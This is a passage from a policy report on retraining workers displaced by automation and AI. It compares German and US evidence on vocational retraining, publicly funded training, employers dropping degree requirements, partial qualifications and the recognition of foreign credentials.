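Like workers displaced by technology, people whose health forces them to leave their occupation may have experience and a certificate that they can no longer use. Echarti, Schüring and O'Donoghue (2019), in *Effects of Vocational Re-training on Employment Outcomes Among Persons with Disabilities*, studied 2,399 such people in Germany, whom the state pension insurer had admitted to retraining in 2005. Of these, 1,754 completed a two-year course, 278 completed a one-year course and 367 completed neither.

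Over eight years, people who completed a two-year course worked an estimated 441 more days and earned an estimated €36,000 more than they would have without completing it. The margins of error are 349 to 534 days and €28,000 to €44,000. The earnings gain is 43 percent of the roughly €84,400 they were predicted to earn without completing the course. Most of it comes from working more, as pay per day of employment rose by only about 5 percent. The share who received a pension for reduced earning capacity fell from 10.2 to 4.2 percent.

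These figures almost certainly overstate how much a course helps someone who starts it. Echarti and colleagues compared people who completed their courses with people who didn't, arguing that both groups had applied for training, met the same conditions and probably had similar health problems. They weighted the groups to match on age, earlier earnings, region, diagnosis and other characteristics. But 48 percent of the non-completers left for medical reasons and 22 percent failed the examination. People who become too ill to finish a course are often too ill to work, and weighting by earnings and health at admission can't correct for an illness that worsened later.

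Suppose 1,000 people start a course that teaches nothing useful. Eight hundred stay well, finish, and each work 1,600 days over the next eight years, as they would have anyway. The other 200 fall ill, leave, and each work 800 days. Comparing the two groups would make the course appear to add 800 days of work per person, when its true effect is zero.

In a further check, Echarti and colleagues excluded people with a recorded medical reason for leaving. That removes one source of bias, but about 63 percent of the remaining non-completers had failed the examination or performed poorly on the course. Whatever made them fail might also have made employers reluctant to hire them.

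The comparison also leaves out most of the lock-in effect, because non-completers lost working time too. They spent an average of 14 months on a course, when people who had never started could have been looking for a job. Kruppe and Lang's estimates avoid both problems because they compare everyone who started, including those who later dropped out, with people who didn't start.

One source of error instead narrows the difference between completers and non-completers. The researchers excluded people with gaps in their employment records, which removed 39 percent of non-completers but only 26 percent of completers. Half of the excluded non-completers were drawing a pension for reduced earning capacity, compared with a third of the excluded completers, so the exclusion left out people who couldn't work more often among non-completers.

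The one-year courses mostly added to existing skills and didn't lead to a certificate in a new occupation. Their graduates worked 405 extra days, almost as many as graduates of the two-year courses, but their extra earnings were €24,000, compared with €36,000 for the two-year graduates. The €12,000 difference isn't a reliable measure of the value of a full qualification, because the margins of error overlap and the one-year graduates were almost four years older and twice as likely to come from eastern Germany, where jobs were scarcer.

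### Retraining after trade shocks

None of these studies measures retraining among people who lost their jobs to automation. The nearest substitute is research on workers whose industries faced new competition from imports. In *Schooled by Trade?*, Conwell and Williams (2022) used a 2 percent sample of German employment records and measured how fast imports from China and eastern Europe had grown in each unemployed person's former industry. To separate foreign competition from changes in Germany's own economy, they used imports into other rich countries to predict German import growth.

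Workers from an industry at the 75th percentile of exposure were about 3 percentage points more likely to train in their first year of unemployment than workers from one at the 25th percentile. About 7.5 percent of unemployed people train in any given year. The pattern was similar, but the estimates were much less precise, among people whose whole workplace had closed, who are unlikely to have lost their jobs through poor performance.

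People who trained were 5 percentage points more likely to be working the following year than similar people who didn't, and those who found work earned about 8 percent more. They were also 21 percentage points more likely to have moved to a different industry. These comparisons adjust for age, education, previous pay and similar characteristics, but not for the possibility that more motivated people are more likely to train.

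Conwell and Williams define "retraining" much more broadly than the German programme does. Their measure includes job application training, careers advice for young people and short computer courses, and the median course lasts four weeks. A gain of 5 points in the next year is plausible after a month's course, but would be impossible for someone who had just started a two-year course and was still in the classroom. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the value of a new certificate, although they show that workers from shrinking industries take up training when it is available.

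Their model also casts some doubt on expanding subsidies. In the model, funding more training with a flat tax on labour left workers as a whole worse off, unless governments could use the money efficiently to remove obstacles to training. The subsidy tended to draw in people who gained little from training or found it costly. In a later version, Conwell, Finlay and Williams (2024) report that import competition did less damage to workers who retrained, though selection could also produce that result.

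Findings about trade may not carry over to automation. *Training or Retiring?*, from 190researchblog, summarises a study that found different patterns of adjustment to the two kinds of shock and concluded that policies designed for trade displacement may not suit automation. A rise in textile imports has little effect on demand for office clerks in other industries, but software that replaces clerks can reduce demand for them in every industry at once. Displaced clerks then have to change occupation, which in Germany usually means earning another certificate.

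### Dropout, age and the life of the new certificate

About 18 percent of the people in the disability study failed to complete their course, counting those whose records the researchers later excluded. The rate for healthy jobseekers may be lower. Someone who spends two years on a course and fails the final examination has gone through the whole lock-in effect without gaining the qualification. Even if the disability study's estimate of €36,000 were accurate, a person with an 82 percent chance of finishing could expect to gain less than €30,000.

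The government introduced the examination bonuses to strengthen trainees' motivation and staying power, according to a 2016 bill in the Bundestag, Germany's parliament. Kruppe's survey covered only whether bonuses would make people more willing to start retraining, so the bonuses may still help people finish.

The law sets no upper age limit for retraining, but few older workers take it. Trainees in Kleifgen and Lang's sample were 36 on average, and most were between their late twenties and early forties. By Kruppe's figures, a man who starts a health care course at 60 would break even at about 65 and a half, a year and a half before the normal German retirement age of 67. A caseworker who has to consider cost could reasonably hesitate to approve the course, and the man might prefer a shorter one.

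The new occupation also has to last long enough for workers to see the gains. The Agency's rules for retraining in firms require that job openings be likely within a reasonable time after the course ends. But men in health care made back their losses only between the fourth and seventh years. A caseworker who approves a course in 2026 therefore needs to judge demand for the occupation in the early 2030s, which is difficult when AI is improving so quickly.

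Lechner, Miquel and Wunsch (2005), in *The curse and blessing of training the unemployed in a changing economy*, followed unemployed people in eastern Germany for eight years after reunification. Training generally raised their employment and earnings in the long run, but the longer programmes didn't help men on average. The researchers attribute this at least partly to caseworkers badly misjudging which skills employers would want.

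Certificates for narrow occupations may also lose value over time. Decker, Bol and Kruse, in *Differences in Occupational Mobility*, cite several studies in which people with vocational education were less likely to have a job late in their careers, and earned less, than people with general education. The usual explanation is that skills specific to one occupation are harder to use elsewhere, which fits Le and Shah's finding on accountants. Retrained adults run the same risk, though a 45-year-old has fewer working years left in which technology could make the new skills obsolete.

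Whether a second certificate raises employment depends on the worker's prospects without it. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Berufsabschluss durch Weiterbildung* reports that a first certificate earned in adulthood raises the chance of employment, while a second raises monthly pay considerably but not employment, because people who already have one certificate are usually in work. That reason doesn't apply to a worker whose first certificate is in an occupation that software has taken over. Her position is closer to that of someone with no certificate, but she still counts as qualified under the law. If her new occupation were later automated too, she would have two certificates that employers no longer wanted, and no legal right to a third course until she had spent more than four years in unskilled work or unemployment.

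## Records of publicly funded retraining in the United States

The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), passed in 2014, provides most federally funded job training in the United States. It can pay for a nursing course or a few weeks of truck-driving lessons. Most of its courses are much shorter than German retraining, and most people who ask for help get career advice but no training.

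### What the programme pays for

A displaced clerk who wants training starts at a local career centre, where a counsellor checks her eligibility and helps her draw up an employment plan. If she qualifies, she gets a voucher and chooses a course from her state's list of approved programmes. Deming, Gable and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Public Job Training*, counted about 75,000 approved programmes from more than 7,000 providers. The average programme enrolled three voucher holders a year. The national database had no figures on completion, employment or earnings for more than three-quarters of the programmes, so the clerk has to choose with little idea of how earlier trainees did.

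Most vouchers have a limit of between $5,000 and $10,000, but the average cost per trainee in 2019 was $1,854. Sector programmes with good trial results cost between $8,000 and $35,000 per person. Trainees must use up other grants, such as the federal Pell Grants for college students, before they can use a voucher. In 2023 other federal grants usually excluded courses shorter than about six months, so vouchers were the only federal help for some short courses. A law passed in 2025 opens Pell Grants to some courses of 8 to 15 weeks from July 2026.

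Two of the law's programmes serve adults. The Adult programme can help anyone aged 18 or over but gives priority to low-income and other disadvantaged people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *State Service Data for the Adult Activities Program*. The Dislocated Worker programme serves people who have lost their jobs or received notice. The US Department of Labor's *Statewide Performance Report* shows that the Dislocated Worker programme helped about 187,000 people in the year to June 2025. About 37,000 of them (20 percent) received training, compared with 44 percent of people in the Adult programme.

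These numbers are small compared with the possible need. If 1% of the 6.1 million Americans in the occupations that Manning and Aguirre rate most vulnerable lost their jobs in a year, they would outnumber all the dislocated workers the programme now trains.

The median approved programme lasts 32 weeks. A quarter last 12 weeks or less, and a quarter last 64 weeks or more. A practical nursing course of 12 to 14 months is longer than most, but within the range that a state can approve. These figures count programmes rather than trainees, who may favour the shorter ones. Heinrich (2018) showed that training length and spending per trainee fell significantly between the federal scheme of the 1980s and its successor.

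### What credentials the courses lead to

The law addresses the credential gap by requiring every approved programme to lead to a job in demand and end in a recognised credential. But each state decides which programmes meet these conditions, and many check little more than whether the provider has paid its taxes and broken no labour laws. Deming and colleagues found more than 21,000 programmes that end in an industry certificate or certification, almost 12,000 in a two-year associate's degree, and more than 10,000 in a community college certificate. The database recorded no credential for nearly 10,000 others.

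In the Department of Labor's latest figures, 75 percent of dislocated workers in the credential measure obtained a credential, but only 38 percent of those who trained had a job related to their training about half a year after leaving. The true share is higher because the Department counts people whose job it doesn't know about as not having a related one. Even so, many people evidently gain a credential and then work in an unrelated job. The most common type of credential is an occupational certificate, according to the US Department of Labor's *PY 2024 Annual Narrative*. The published totals don't show whether employers in the occupation ask for that certificate.

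Older dislocated workers earned credentials almost as often as younger ones, at a rate of 70 percent for people aged 60 or over and 76 percent for people aged 25 to 44. But only 50 percent of the older group had a job in the second quarter after leaving the program, compared with 73 percent of the younger group. Some had presumably retired. For others, employers' attitudes or poor health may have been a bigger obstacle than the lack of a credential.

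A credential can also lead to a badly paid occupation. Medical assistant courses are the most common approved courses, and nursing assistant courses are the fourth most common. Deming and colleagues report that people who took either typically earned less than $24,000 a year afterwards, and they estimate that over 40 percent of all trainees earned less than $25,000. A clerk who used to earn $32,000 would lose pay by moving into either job.

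### The Retrainability Index

Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, asked whether the programme moves people away from work that machines are likely to take over. Jacobs works at Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and Canedy at the Forecasting Research Institute. They used over 23 million participation records from 2017 to 2023 and gave each participant a score, the Retrainability Index:

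I = 0.5 × W − 0.25 × C − 0.25 × M

W is the change in pay between the three quarters before the programme and the four quarters after it. C is the change in how much of the job consists of routine mental tasks, such as data entry, and M is the corresponding change for routine manual tasks, such as repetitive work on a machine. Jacobs and Canedy use routine tasks as a proxy for automation exposure because the work computers had replaced up to then was mostly routine. W, C, M and the index itself each lie between −1 and 1, where zero means no change.

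Suppose a clerk's pay rises by 0.02 on this scale, her routine mental tasks fall by 0.20 and her routine manual tasks rise by 0.04. Her score is 0.01 + 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.05. The average score in the data is also 0.05, but the median participant scored 0.01, which is almost no change.

Jacobs and Canedy report that 45 percent of participants returned to the same industry and 27 percent to the same occupation. Nearly three-quarters therefore changed occupation, although errors in coding occupations probably inflate that share, as they did in the household survey. The stronger evidence for their conclusion is that routine scores barely changed for most participants, meaning that the new job was usually about as routine as the old one.

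Jacobs and Canedy write that people who received formal training made small improvements in this respect, but their formula implies the opposite. Trainees averaged 0.17 for W, 0.02 for C and 0.06 for M, and these figures give the reported score of 0.06 only if positive values of C and M mean more routine work. The average trainee therefore moved into slightly more routine manual work. This is plausible because the most common job after training was heavy truck driver, held by 16.1 percent of trainees with a recorded occupation.

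Another 5.2 percent became registered nurses and 4.8 percent became practical nurses. All three occupations require a licence, and together they account for roughly a quarter of these trainees. Before training, the most common jobs were customer service representative and cashier. Some of the nurses may already have worked in nursing and used the voucher to move up a grade. Still, this is better evidence than anything in the index that public training can get people into occupations for which they lacked the credentials.

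The index has serious limits. Jacobs and Canedy could calculate this version for only about 230,000 records, or 1 percent, because most records lack occupation codes. It leaves out people with no recorded pay after the programme, including those who found no work, which makes the results look better than they were. Only 4.5 percent of all participants received formal training, so averages for the whole programme mostly reflect the effects of career advice and job-search help. Routine scores are also a poor guide to which jobs AI can do. A warehouse worker who became a paralegal would probably score well, even though language models can do much of a paralegal's work.

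### Why pay recovers after a bad year

Over three-quarters of trainees earned more after the programme than before it. Much of that gain is probably recovery from a fall in earnings before enrolment, which economists call the Ashenfelter dip after Orley Ashenfelter, who studied training programmes in the 1970s. Training lotteries are designed to rule out this explanation.

Suppose a clerk normally earns $9,000 a quarter. In the three quarters before she enters the programme, she earns $9,000, $2,000 and $1,000, an average of $4,000. Afterwards she finds a job that pays $8,000 a quarter. Her recorded pay has doubled from that average, although she earns 11 percent less than before her layoff.

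Trainees had more room for this kind of recovery than other participants, since they entered with about half the earnings. The data also contain a cluster of people whose pay score rose by about 0.8. The pay scale is roughly logarithmic and runs from the lowest pay in the data to the highest, so a rise of 0.8 means going from almost no earnings to something like a normal wage. Most of these people had probably been out of work, though Jacobs and Canedy describe them as having moved into much better-paid occupations.

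To remove the effect of the recovery, Jacobs and Canedy matched 64,527 trainees with participants of similar age, previous pay, occupation and location who received no training. The trainees scored 0.009 lower. In a separate comparison of 1,483 pairs, people in registered apprenticeships scored 0.038 higher than their matches. Neither set of matches was close, and many people in the comparison groups were matched with more than one trainee. Jacobs and Canedy call the estimates suggestive.

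### A more favourable reading of the same records

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, used records from the same federal system and reached a much more hopeful conclusion. They matched about 108,000 people who trained between 2012 and 2023 with people who received only job search help. The people in each pair had left the programme in the same year, came from the same broad occupational group and had similar exposure to AI. They were also as alike as possible in age, sex, education and place. The two groups had earned nearly the same in the three quarters before they entered the programme.

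After the programme, trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI earned about $1,470 a quarter (around 14 percent) more than their counterparts. Trainees from less exposed occupations gained more. Trainees who aimed for another highly exposed occupation gained about $1,040, 29 percent less than the average for highly exposed workers. Hyman and colleagues infer that AI-exposed workers do better by moving away from AI than by specialising in it.

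The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Hyman and colleagues measured only pay, whereas half of the Retrainability Index depends on routine tasks. The index places pay on a logarithmic scale from the lowest-paid to the highest-paid worker, so a 14 percent raise moves a worker only 1 to 3 percent of the way along it, and the formula then halves that gain. The extra routine work that trainees took on, though small, could cancel out what remains. A cashier who becomes a truck driver can earn considerably more and still have a lower score.

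Neither study follows people for more than a year after they leave training. Neither counts the pay lost during the course, because the records used by Hyman and colleagues stop when a person enters and resume when they leave. If a displaced clerk gave up $13,000 to train for a year, as in the earlier example, a gain of $1,470 a quarter would take a little over two years to repay her, if it lasted. Hyman and colleagues also restricted their main sample to people with earnings in every observed quarter. This excludes a clerk who had been out of work for six months, though they report almost identical results when they relax the rule.

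The matched people may not have been alike. Caseworkers decide who gets training, and Hyman and colleagues think this makes selection partly random, because two similar workers may meet different caseworkers. But caseworkers may also pick people who seem determined, as they may in Germany, and the records don't measure determination.

A better design would compare people whose caseworkers differ in how readily they approve training. If a career centre assigns people to whichever caseworker is free, those who meet a generous caseworker should resemble those who meet a strict one in every respect except their chance of training. A difference in their later earnings would then come from the training. Hyman and colleagues couldn't do this because the records don't identify the caseworker.

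A revised version with data up to 2024 suggests larger and more recent gains. Hyman and colleagues estimate that workers from highly exposed occupations gained about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 in 2022 to 2024. They attribute the increase mainly to moves into less exposed occupations and partly to more courses that teach skills useful alongside AI. In the first version, they linked high returns to the labor shortage in those years, when employers hired people they would normally have passed over and a certificate may have helped employers choose among applicants.

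Licences may explain some of this. Nursing and truck driving are less exposed to AI than office work, and both require a licence. Hyman and colleagues mention licensing barriers as one reason why training might raise pay without teaching any AI skills, but they had no data on which trainees needed a licence. The Department of Labor's records distinguish types of credential, so researchers could check whether the gains are concentrated among people who obtained a licence. That would be more useful to a displaced clerk than an average over truck drivers, nurses and people who learned spreadsheets.

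### Workers displaced by trade

Trade Adjustment Assistance, another federal programme, retrains workers who lost their jobs to imports or outsourcing. It serves only displaced workers, whereas many WIOA participants are young or have low incomes and have never had a steady job. *AI & the Retraining Challenge*, Jacobs's history of American retraining, describes a 2012 evaluation of the programme. In the first two years after their layoff, participants were less likely to have a job than similar workers who didn't take part. After four years, they still worked less and earned slightly less.

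The early loss is the lock-in effect, and four years may be too soon to judge the rest. German men who retrained for health care were also well behind after four years but broke even in the sixth. Jacobs and Canedy acknowledge that the benefits of retraining under Trade Adjustment Assistance can take years to appear.

The same programme also offers wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a job that pays less than the old one. Jacobs and Canedy cite recent evidence that it raised employment in the short run and total earnings in the long run. Wage insurance does not close the credential gap, but it reduces the income a worker loses by taking a job already open to her. This is probably a better option than retraining for people with few working years left in which to recover the cost of a course.

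These results come from a period when workers displaced from particular industries could still look for work in offices, shops and warehouses elsewhere. Jacobson and colleagues found gains among displaced men at community colleges in Washington State in the early 1990s, when language models did not threaten any of the jobs the men trained for. Jacobs and Canedy use records that run only to 2023, and they say that AI had little or no effect on the labour market before then.

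### Proposals for change

Jacobs concludes that governments shouldn't assume public retraining will help people displaced by AI. He points to a ten-year federal evaluation, published in 2019, in which intensive one-to-one career advice raised employment and earnings but training did not. That evaluation had a better comparison group than either of the matched studies. But it tested the system as a whole, so a few good courses could have had too little effect on the average to be noticed among thousands of weak ones.

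Hyman and colleagues found the largest gains from retraining in years when employers were short of staff, which gives supporters a reason to expand it, at least in such conditions. A wave of layoffs caused by AI would probably bring the opposite conditions, with many applicants for each vacancy, and the records from 2022 to 2024 don't show that a new certificate would be worth $3,000 a quarter then. Card and colleagues' review, however, suggests that training works better when jobs are scarce. This disagreement matters a great deal for policy, but neither body of evidence comes from an economy where software was eliminating the same occupation everywhere at once.

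*Gaps in State Workforce Priorities, Needs, and Training Programs* (Leigh, Gable and Sualehi, 2026), a study by the RAND research institute, examines the workforce plans that states and territories wrote for 2024 to 2027. Only fifteen of the plans define what makes a credential valuable, and only eight of those set a measurable standard, such as a target wage increase. On average, 38 percent of a state's approved programmes train people solely for jobs that are both in demand and of high quality.

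People who complete approved courses fill about 14 percent of the openings in such jobs. Even practical nursing, one of the most popular choices, has more openings than graduates. Some states train thousands more phlebotomists (who draw blood), emergency medical technicians and computer programmers than they have jobs for. The surplus of programmers is likely to grow as AI does more of the coding.

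Leigh and colleagues recommend a shared federal definition of a valuable credential, shorter lists of target occupations and stricter approval of courses. These changes would help a clerk avoid a certificate that employers ignore. They wouldn't by themselves create more places on nursing courses, which would be a better choice for her, though Leigh and colleagues also suggest that states consider expanding existing programmes.

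The Trump administration has proposed merging the federal programmes into one fund called "Make America Skilled Again". According to Jacobs, this could cut spending sharply and replace much of the current training with apprenticeships, although he expected Congress to change the plan. Jacobs and Canedy also favour apprenticeships, which pay a wage during training, and other training run with employers.

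The evidence for apprenticeships comes from an unusual group, however. The apprentices in the records were 28 years old on average, compared with 37 for other participants, and were more likely to already have a job. Fewer than 13,000 of the roughly one million people who trained were apprentices. Employers choose their apprentices, and if they prefer a 28-year-old with a job to a 50-year-old clerk without one, the clerk could be no closer to the certificate than before.

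## Hiring without the full qualification: employers, partial certificates and licence reform

A clerk who can't earn the usual certificate might still get the job if employers stopped asking for it, or if the state accepted less than the full course. German employers have good reason to consider this. According to *Quereinstiege als Erfolgsmodell?* (Herzer, Flake and colleagues, 2026), a study by an employer-funded institute in Cologne, they were short of about 370,000 suitably qualified workers on average in 2025, while 1.98 million unemployed people had no vacancy that matched their qualifications. About 505,000 of those unemployed people wanted jobs that normally need an apprenticeship, further training or a degree.

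### German firms that hire career changers

Herzer and colleagues surveyed 826 private firms in July and August 2025 about career changers, people who lack matching training or experience for their job. About 61 percent of the firms employed at least one, another 6.5 percent had done so in the previous three years, and 3.6 percent planned to. Roughly a quarter employed none and had no plans to. Herzer and colleagues write that these firms can hardly imagine hiring a career changer, often because of occupational rules.

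The firms' answers only partly support that explanation. Among firms with no experience of career changers, 17 percent of small ones and 31 percent of large ones said regulation made hiring them difficult. Between 34 and 42 percent, depending on size, had no suitable work for them, and 31 percent of small firms thought training them would take too long. Since most German firms are small, regulation probably deters only about one private firm in twenty.

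That figure understates the barrier to licensed jobs. The survey excludes the public sector, which runs many hospitals and most schools. It also counts firms rather than jobs, so a private clinic with one career changer in its kitchen is classed as open to career changers even if every nursing post requires a licence.

Three-quarters of the firms with career changers had at least one who had completed vocational training. About 35 percent had one with no vocational qualification, and roughly 40 percent had one with a foreign qualification. Only about three in ten had taken on someone previously unemployed, which is discouraging for displaced workers. Nobody counted how many career changers of each kind the firms employed, so these shares don't describe the typical career changer.

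Nearly all firms with experience of career changers wanted motivation and a personality that fitted the team, and about four-fifths thought it important to try applicants out at work. Between 40 and 44 percent considered a formal qualification in another occupation important. A week of trial work may therefore help the German industrial clerk more than the certificate she earned at 20.

About 86 percent of these firms said that their experience had been good. Their answers don't show how well the applicants they turned away would have done the job, so they can't show whether the firms' standards are too strict. The survey also seems to count firms that gave up on career changers more than three years earlier as having no experience, which would leave out some of the failures.

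Firms also seem more flexible when they are short of staff. Of the firms with serious recruitment problems, 48 percent had career changers without any vocational qualification, compared with 34 percent of those with few problems. If automation put many skilled people out of work at once, firms could again insist on the certificate.

### Dropped degree requirements in the United States

In a 2026 Lumina Foundation and Gallup survey of 2,000 American employers, 23 percent said they had removed degree requirements from some jobs over the past three years, and another 20 percent said they were doing so, according to BestColleges' *Employers Nix Degree Requirements, But Data Shows Most Still Value College*.

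In *Skills-Based Hiring*, Sigelman, Fuller and Martin (2024) examined whether firms hired different people after dropping degree requirements. They identified 11,300 roles, each an occupation at one large firm, for which the firm had dropped the requirement in 2014 or later, and used online career histories to compare hires before and after. The share of new hires without a bachelor's degree rose by 3.5 percentage points. But firms had dropped the requirement for only 3.6 percent of roles, so the change benefited about 97,000 people in 2023, or roughly one in 800 of that year's 77 million hires.

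Almost all of the change came from 37 percent of the firms. Another 45 percent hired much the same kinds of people as before, and 18 percent hired more people without degrees for a while and then went back. The 45 percent had started with slightly more hires without degrees, so they may have had less room to change. Sigelman and colleagues also point out that a hiring manager compares candidates with one another. A degree can still decide who is hired after the employer removes it from the advert.

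The comparison of hiring before and after the adverts changed has two weaknesses. Employers were short of staff for much of the period and might have hired more people without degrees anyway, in which case the effect of the new adverts was even smaller than 3.5 points. Online career histories also probably miss many clerical workers, who have less reason to post them.

Several other sources compare announcements with hiring. *Credential Fluency* (Rao, Weathers and Martin, 2026) covers more than 1,000 large employers. Higher Ed Dive reports LinkedIn's comparison of adverts and hires on its site. *Tearing the Paper Ceiling* (Heck, Corcoran de Castillo and colleagues, 2024) analyses job adverts from state governments, 25 of which have promised since 2022 to remove unnecessary degree requirements. The Hechinger Report's *No college degree, no problem?* gives Colorado's own hiring figures.

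| Source | Change in adverts or rules | Change in hires |
|---|---|---|
| Sigelman and colleagues | Large firms dropped the degree from 3.6% of roles | +3.5 points without a degree in those roles |
| Rao and colleagues | Firms dropped degree requirements | +2 points with a non-degree credential |
| Higher Ed Dive, financial services | Adverts without a degree requirement grew 354% faster than others | Hires without degrees grew 6% faster than others |
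| Heck and colleagues, state governments | Share of adverts requiring a degree fell 2.5 points per year of the policy | Not measured |
| The Hechinger Report, Colorado | About 80% of job classes emphasise skills over degrees | 25% without a degree in 2024, about the same as in 2023 |

The 354 percent figure compares two growth rates. If adverts requiring a degree grew by 2 percent, those without the requirement would have grown by about 9 percent, a much smaller difference than the figure suggests. The 2 points that Rao and colleagues report are also easy to misread, because they refer to hires with a certificate or similar credential, some of whom also have degrees.

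Sources disagree on what share of the people Colorado's state government hired in 2024 lacked a bachelor's degree. The Hechinger Report puts it at 25 percent for the year. The consulting firm McKinsey, a partner in the effort, reports that it rose from 36 percent in January to 54 percent in December, a range with a midpoint of 45 percent. Both sources say that the state hired about 1,588 such people that year, which implies about 6,350 hires in total at 25 percent but about 3,500 at 45 percent. The two percentages must therefore refer to different groups of hires. The Hechinger Report's figure is the better guide to whether the policy changed anything, because it covers a full year and can be compared with an earlier one. Maryland and Pennsylvania, which acted early, record the education of applicants but not of the people they hire.

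Few of the remaining degree requirements in government jobs come from law. The Texas State Auditor's Office's *Report on Expanding State Job Opportunities for Individuals Without a Bachelor's Degree* (2026) reviewed 336 groups of state jobs and found that laws or regulations require a degree for 31 of them. Agencies could waive the requirement for the other 305.

Adverts can also make employers look stricter than they are. *The Skillability Index* (Woodyard, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) identifies firms that often hire people without a degree although their adverts still ask for one. An experienced secretary without a degree who is put off by such an advert misses a job she might have got.

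Certificates can sometimes take the place of a degree. Rao and colleagues estimate how much a certificate raises the chance that a firm will hire someone without a degree. The gain was largest for information security engineers (about 23 percent), and most other occupations near the top of the list were also in IT. Pharmacy aides, at about 14 percent, were an exception. Some of the gain may not come from the certificate itself, because certificate holders may be more motivated or better informed than other applicants. The list is of little help to a clerk who wants to leave computer work because AI is taking it over.

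The preference for graduates could become stronger. *Employers Say AI Will Make College Degrees More Important* (Palmer, 2026) reports on an October 2026 survey in which 48 percent of employers said that AI would make degrees more important, and most preferred graduates even where the job didn't require a degree. The Hechinger Report traces many of the old degree requirements to the recession that began in 2007, when employers had far more applicants than vacancies and used degrees to screen them. Mass displacement by AI would again leave employers with far more applicants than vacancies.

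### Partial qualifications

A partial qualification certifies a worker's skills in one part of a recognised occupation. In Germany, training providers typically divide an occupation into five to eight modules of a few months each. A displaced clerk who wanted to work in warehousing might begin with the module on receiving and storing goods. If she passed the test at the end, she would receive a certificate, and a warehouse could employ her for that part of the work. If she later completed all the modules, she could apply to sit the same final examination as an apprentice.

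The modules could work like the series of short courses that IZA World of Labor suggests for reducing lock-in. They would have the same weakness in occupations such as nursing, where only the complete qualification counts, but a trainee who stopped halfway would at least keep the certificates she had earned.

The value of a single module depends on how employers divide up the work. Herzer and colleagues cite a Bertelsmann Stiftung study in which many firms didn't need every skill in the occupation they advertised. They also cite research showing that small firms are less open to partly qualified people, since one employee often has to cover the whole job. In their own survey, 45 percent of small firms and 63 percent of large ones helped career changers earn partial or full qualifications while working. The survey question combined partial and full qualifications, so the results don't show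 how many firms used modules.

Only about 4 percent of small firms worked with an outside programme that prepared and placed career changers, roughly as American sector programmes do. These firms were especially satisfied, although they may have been better at training to begin with.

### Validation of prior learning

Validation of prior learning certifies skills someone learned at work, without requiring a course. Since January 2025, people in Germany have had a legal right to it in occupations that have an ordinary apprenticeship. An applicant must be at least 25, have no certificate in the occupation, and have worked in it for at least one and a half times the normal length of training, which is four and a half years for a three-year apprenticeship.

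A 45-year-old who has stored and dispatched goods for ten years without a certificate, and whose warehouse has brought in robots, can apply to his local chamber of commerce to have his skills assessed. He names the occupation he wants to be compared against and describes his experience. Assessors who know the occupation then watch him work and question him about it. If he can do everything a trained worker can, the chamber certifies that his skills are fully comparable. If he can do most of it, he receives a document listing the skills he has shown, and he can apply to have the rest assessed later.

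The new document is not an apprenticeship certificate, although it can give access to advanced training. An employer who asks for the apprenticeship certificate by custom can accept or ignore the new document. The same worker could instead take the apprentices' final examination as an outside candidate, which requires the same amount of experience and leads to the ordinary certificate, but is harder for people who are out of practice at written examinations.

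Employers can also use computer tests called MYSKILLS, which present situations from an occupation and measure how well people handle them. The tests are quicker than an assessment at a chamber, but they don't lead to a recognised qualification.

Since 2002, France has gone further by letting people with relevant experience earn the diploma itself, with the same legal standing as one earned by study. Candidates first show that their experience fits the diploma. They then write a long account of their work and discuss it with a jury of teachers and practitioners, who can award the whole diploma, part of it or nothing. The diplomas available include the one for care assistants, an occupation where the document matters a great deal. Take-up has been small, peaking around 2010 at about 30,000 full diplomas a year.

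The effect of these procedures on employment is hard to measure. People who completed the German one have not worked long enough since then to show how it affected their careers. In France, comparing people who earned the diploma with people who gave up would partly measure persistence, since writing the account takes months. The same problem distorted the study of German retraining for people with disabilities.

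Validating work experience does little for a worker who has to change occupation. An office clerk, for example, has no warehouse or nursing experience to certify. Validation helps people who lose a job they did without the formal qualification, because they can then apply elsewhere in the same occupation. But if automation is shrinking that occupation, the certificate will soon be worth less.

### Recognition of foreign qualifications

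Studying immigrants is a better way to test what a credential is worth by itself. When a German authority recognises the diploma of a nurse who trained in Manila, her skills stay the same, but hospitals can now employ her as a nurse. If her chances of work jump at that point, much of the increase must come from the recognition itself.

The economists Herbert Brücker, Albrecht Glitz, Adrian Lerche and Agnese Romiti linked a survey of immigrants in Germany to administrative records to follow people month by month before, during and after they applied to have their foreign qualifications recognised. After three years, full recognition had raised the chance of having a job by 24.5 percentage points and hourly wages by 19.8 percent, compared with immigrants without recognition. The employment gain came largely from people entering licensed occupations.

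That is more than the 16-point peak that Kleifgen and Lang found for German retraining, and recognition doesn't normally take two years of full-time study. The two groups differ greatly, but the comparison suggests that lacking the credential can by itself keep a trained person out of work.

Immigrants choose when to apply, however, and a job offer from a hospital is a strong reason to do so, so part of the jump might reflect the offer. Silke Anger, Jacopo Bassetto and Malte Sandner avoided this problem by studying a change in German law. In 2012 Germany gave immigrants from outside the European Union much better access to recognition, which EU immigrants already had, and the study compared the two groups before and after. The share of non-EU immigrants with a recognised qualification rose by about 15 percent, their employment in licensed occupations rose by almost 19 percent, and their wages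 in those occupations rose by about 4 percent. The study found no sign that Germans in those occupations lost jobs or pay.

The percentages aren't directly comparable with the larger figure of 24.5 points, because the law changed the position of only some immigrants and the 19 percent is a rise relative to a low starting level. Both studies show that recognition opens licensed work to people with the training.

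How far this carries over to displaced workers depends on how much of the skill they already have. It applies best to people like the lawyer who moves between American states, partly to a care helper who has done much of a nurse's work for years, and hardly to the office clerk, who also has a large skill gap. The 24.5 points are better read as an estimate of how much closing the credential gap can help people who have no other gap.

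Displaced workers might also gain less than immigrants because their skills are harder to document. German officials can base recognition of an immigrant nurse's training on a diploma from a school they can look up. A displaced worker who learned on the job has only references and the skills she can demonstrate, and employers may have less trust in a certificate based on these. But she speaks the language and knows local employers, so she would probably start from a better position than the average immigrant.

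The two kinds of evidence overlap in the German employer survey. Around 40 percent of firms with career changers had at least one whose vocational qualification was foreign. Some of these people may be fully trained for the work they do, and would no longer count as career changers once an authority recognised their certificates.

### Easier licences

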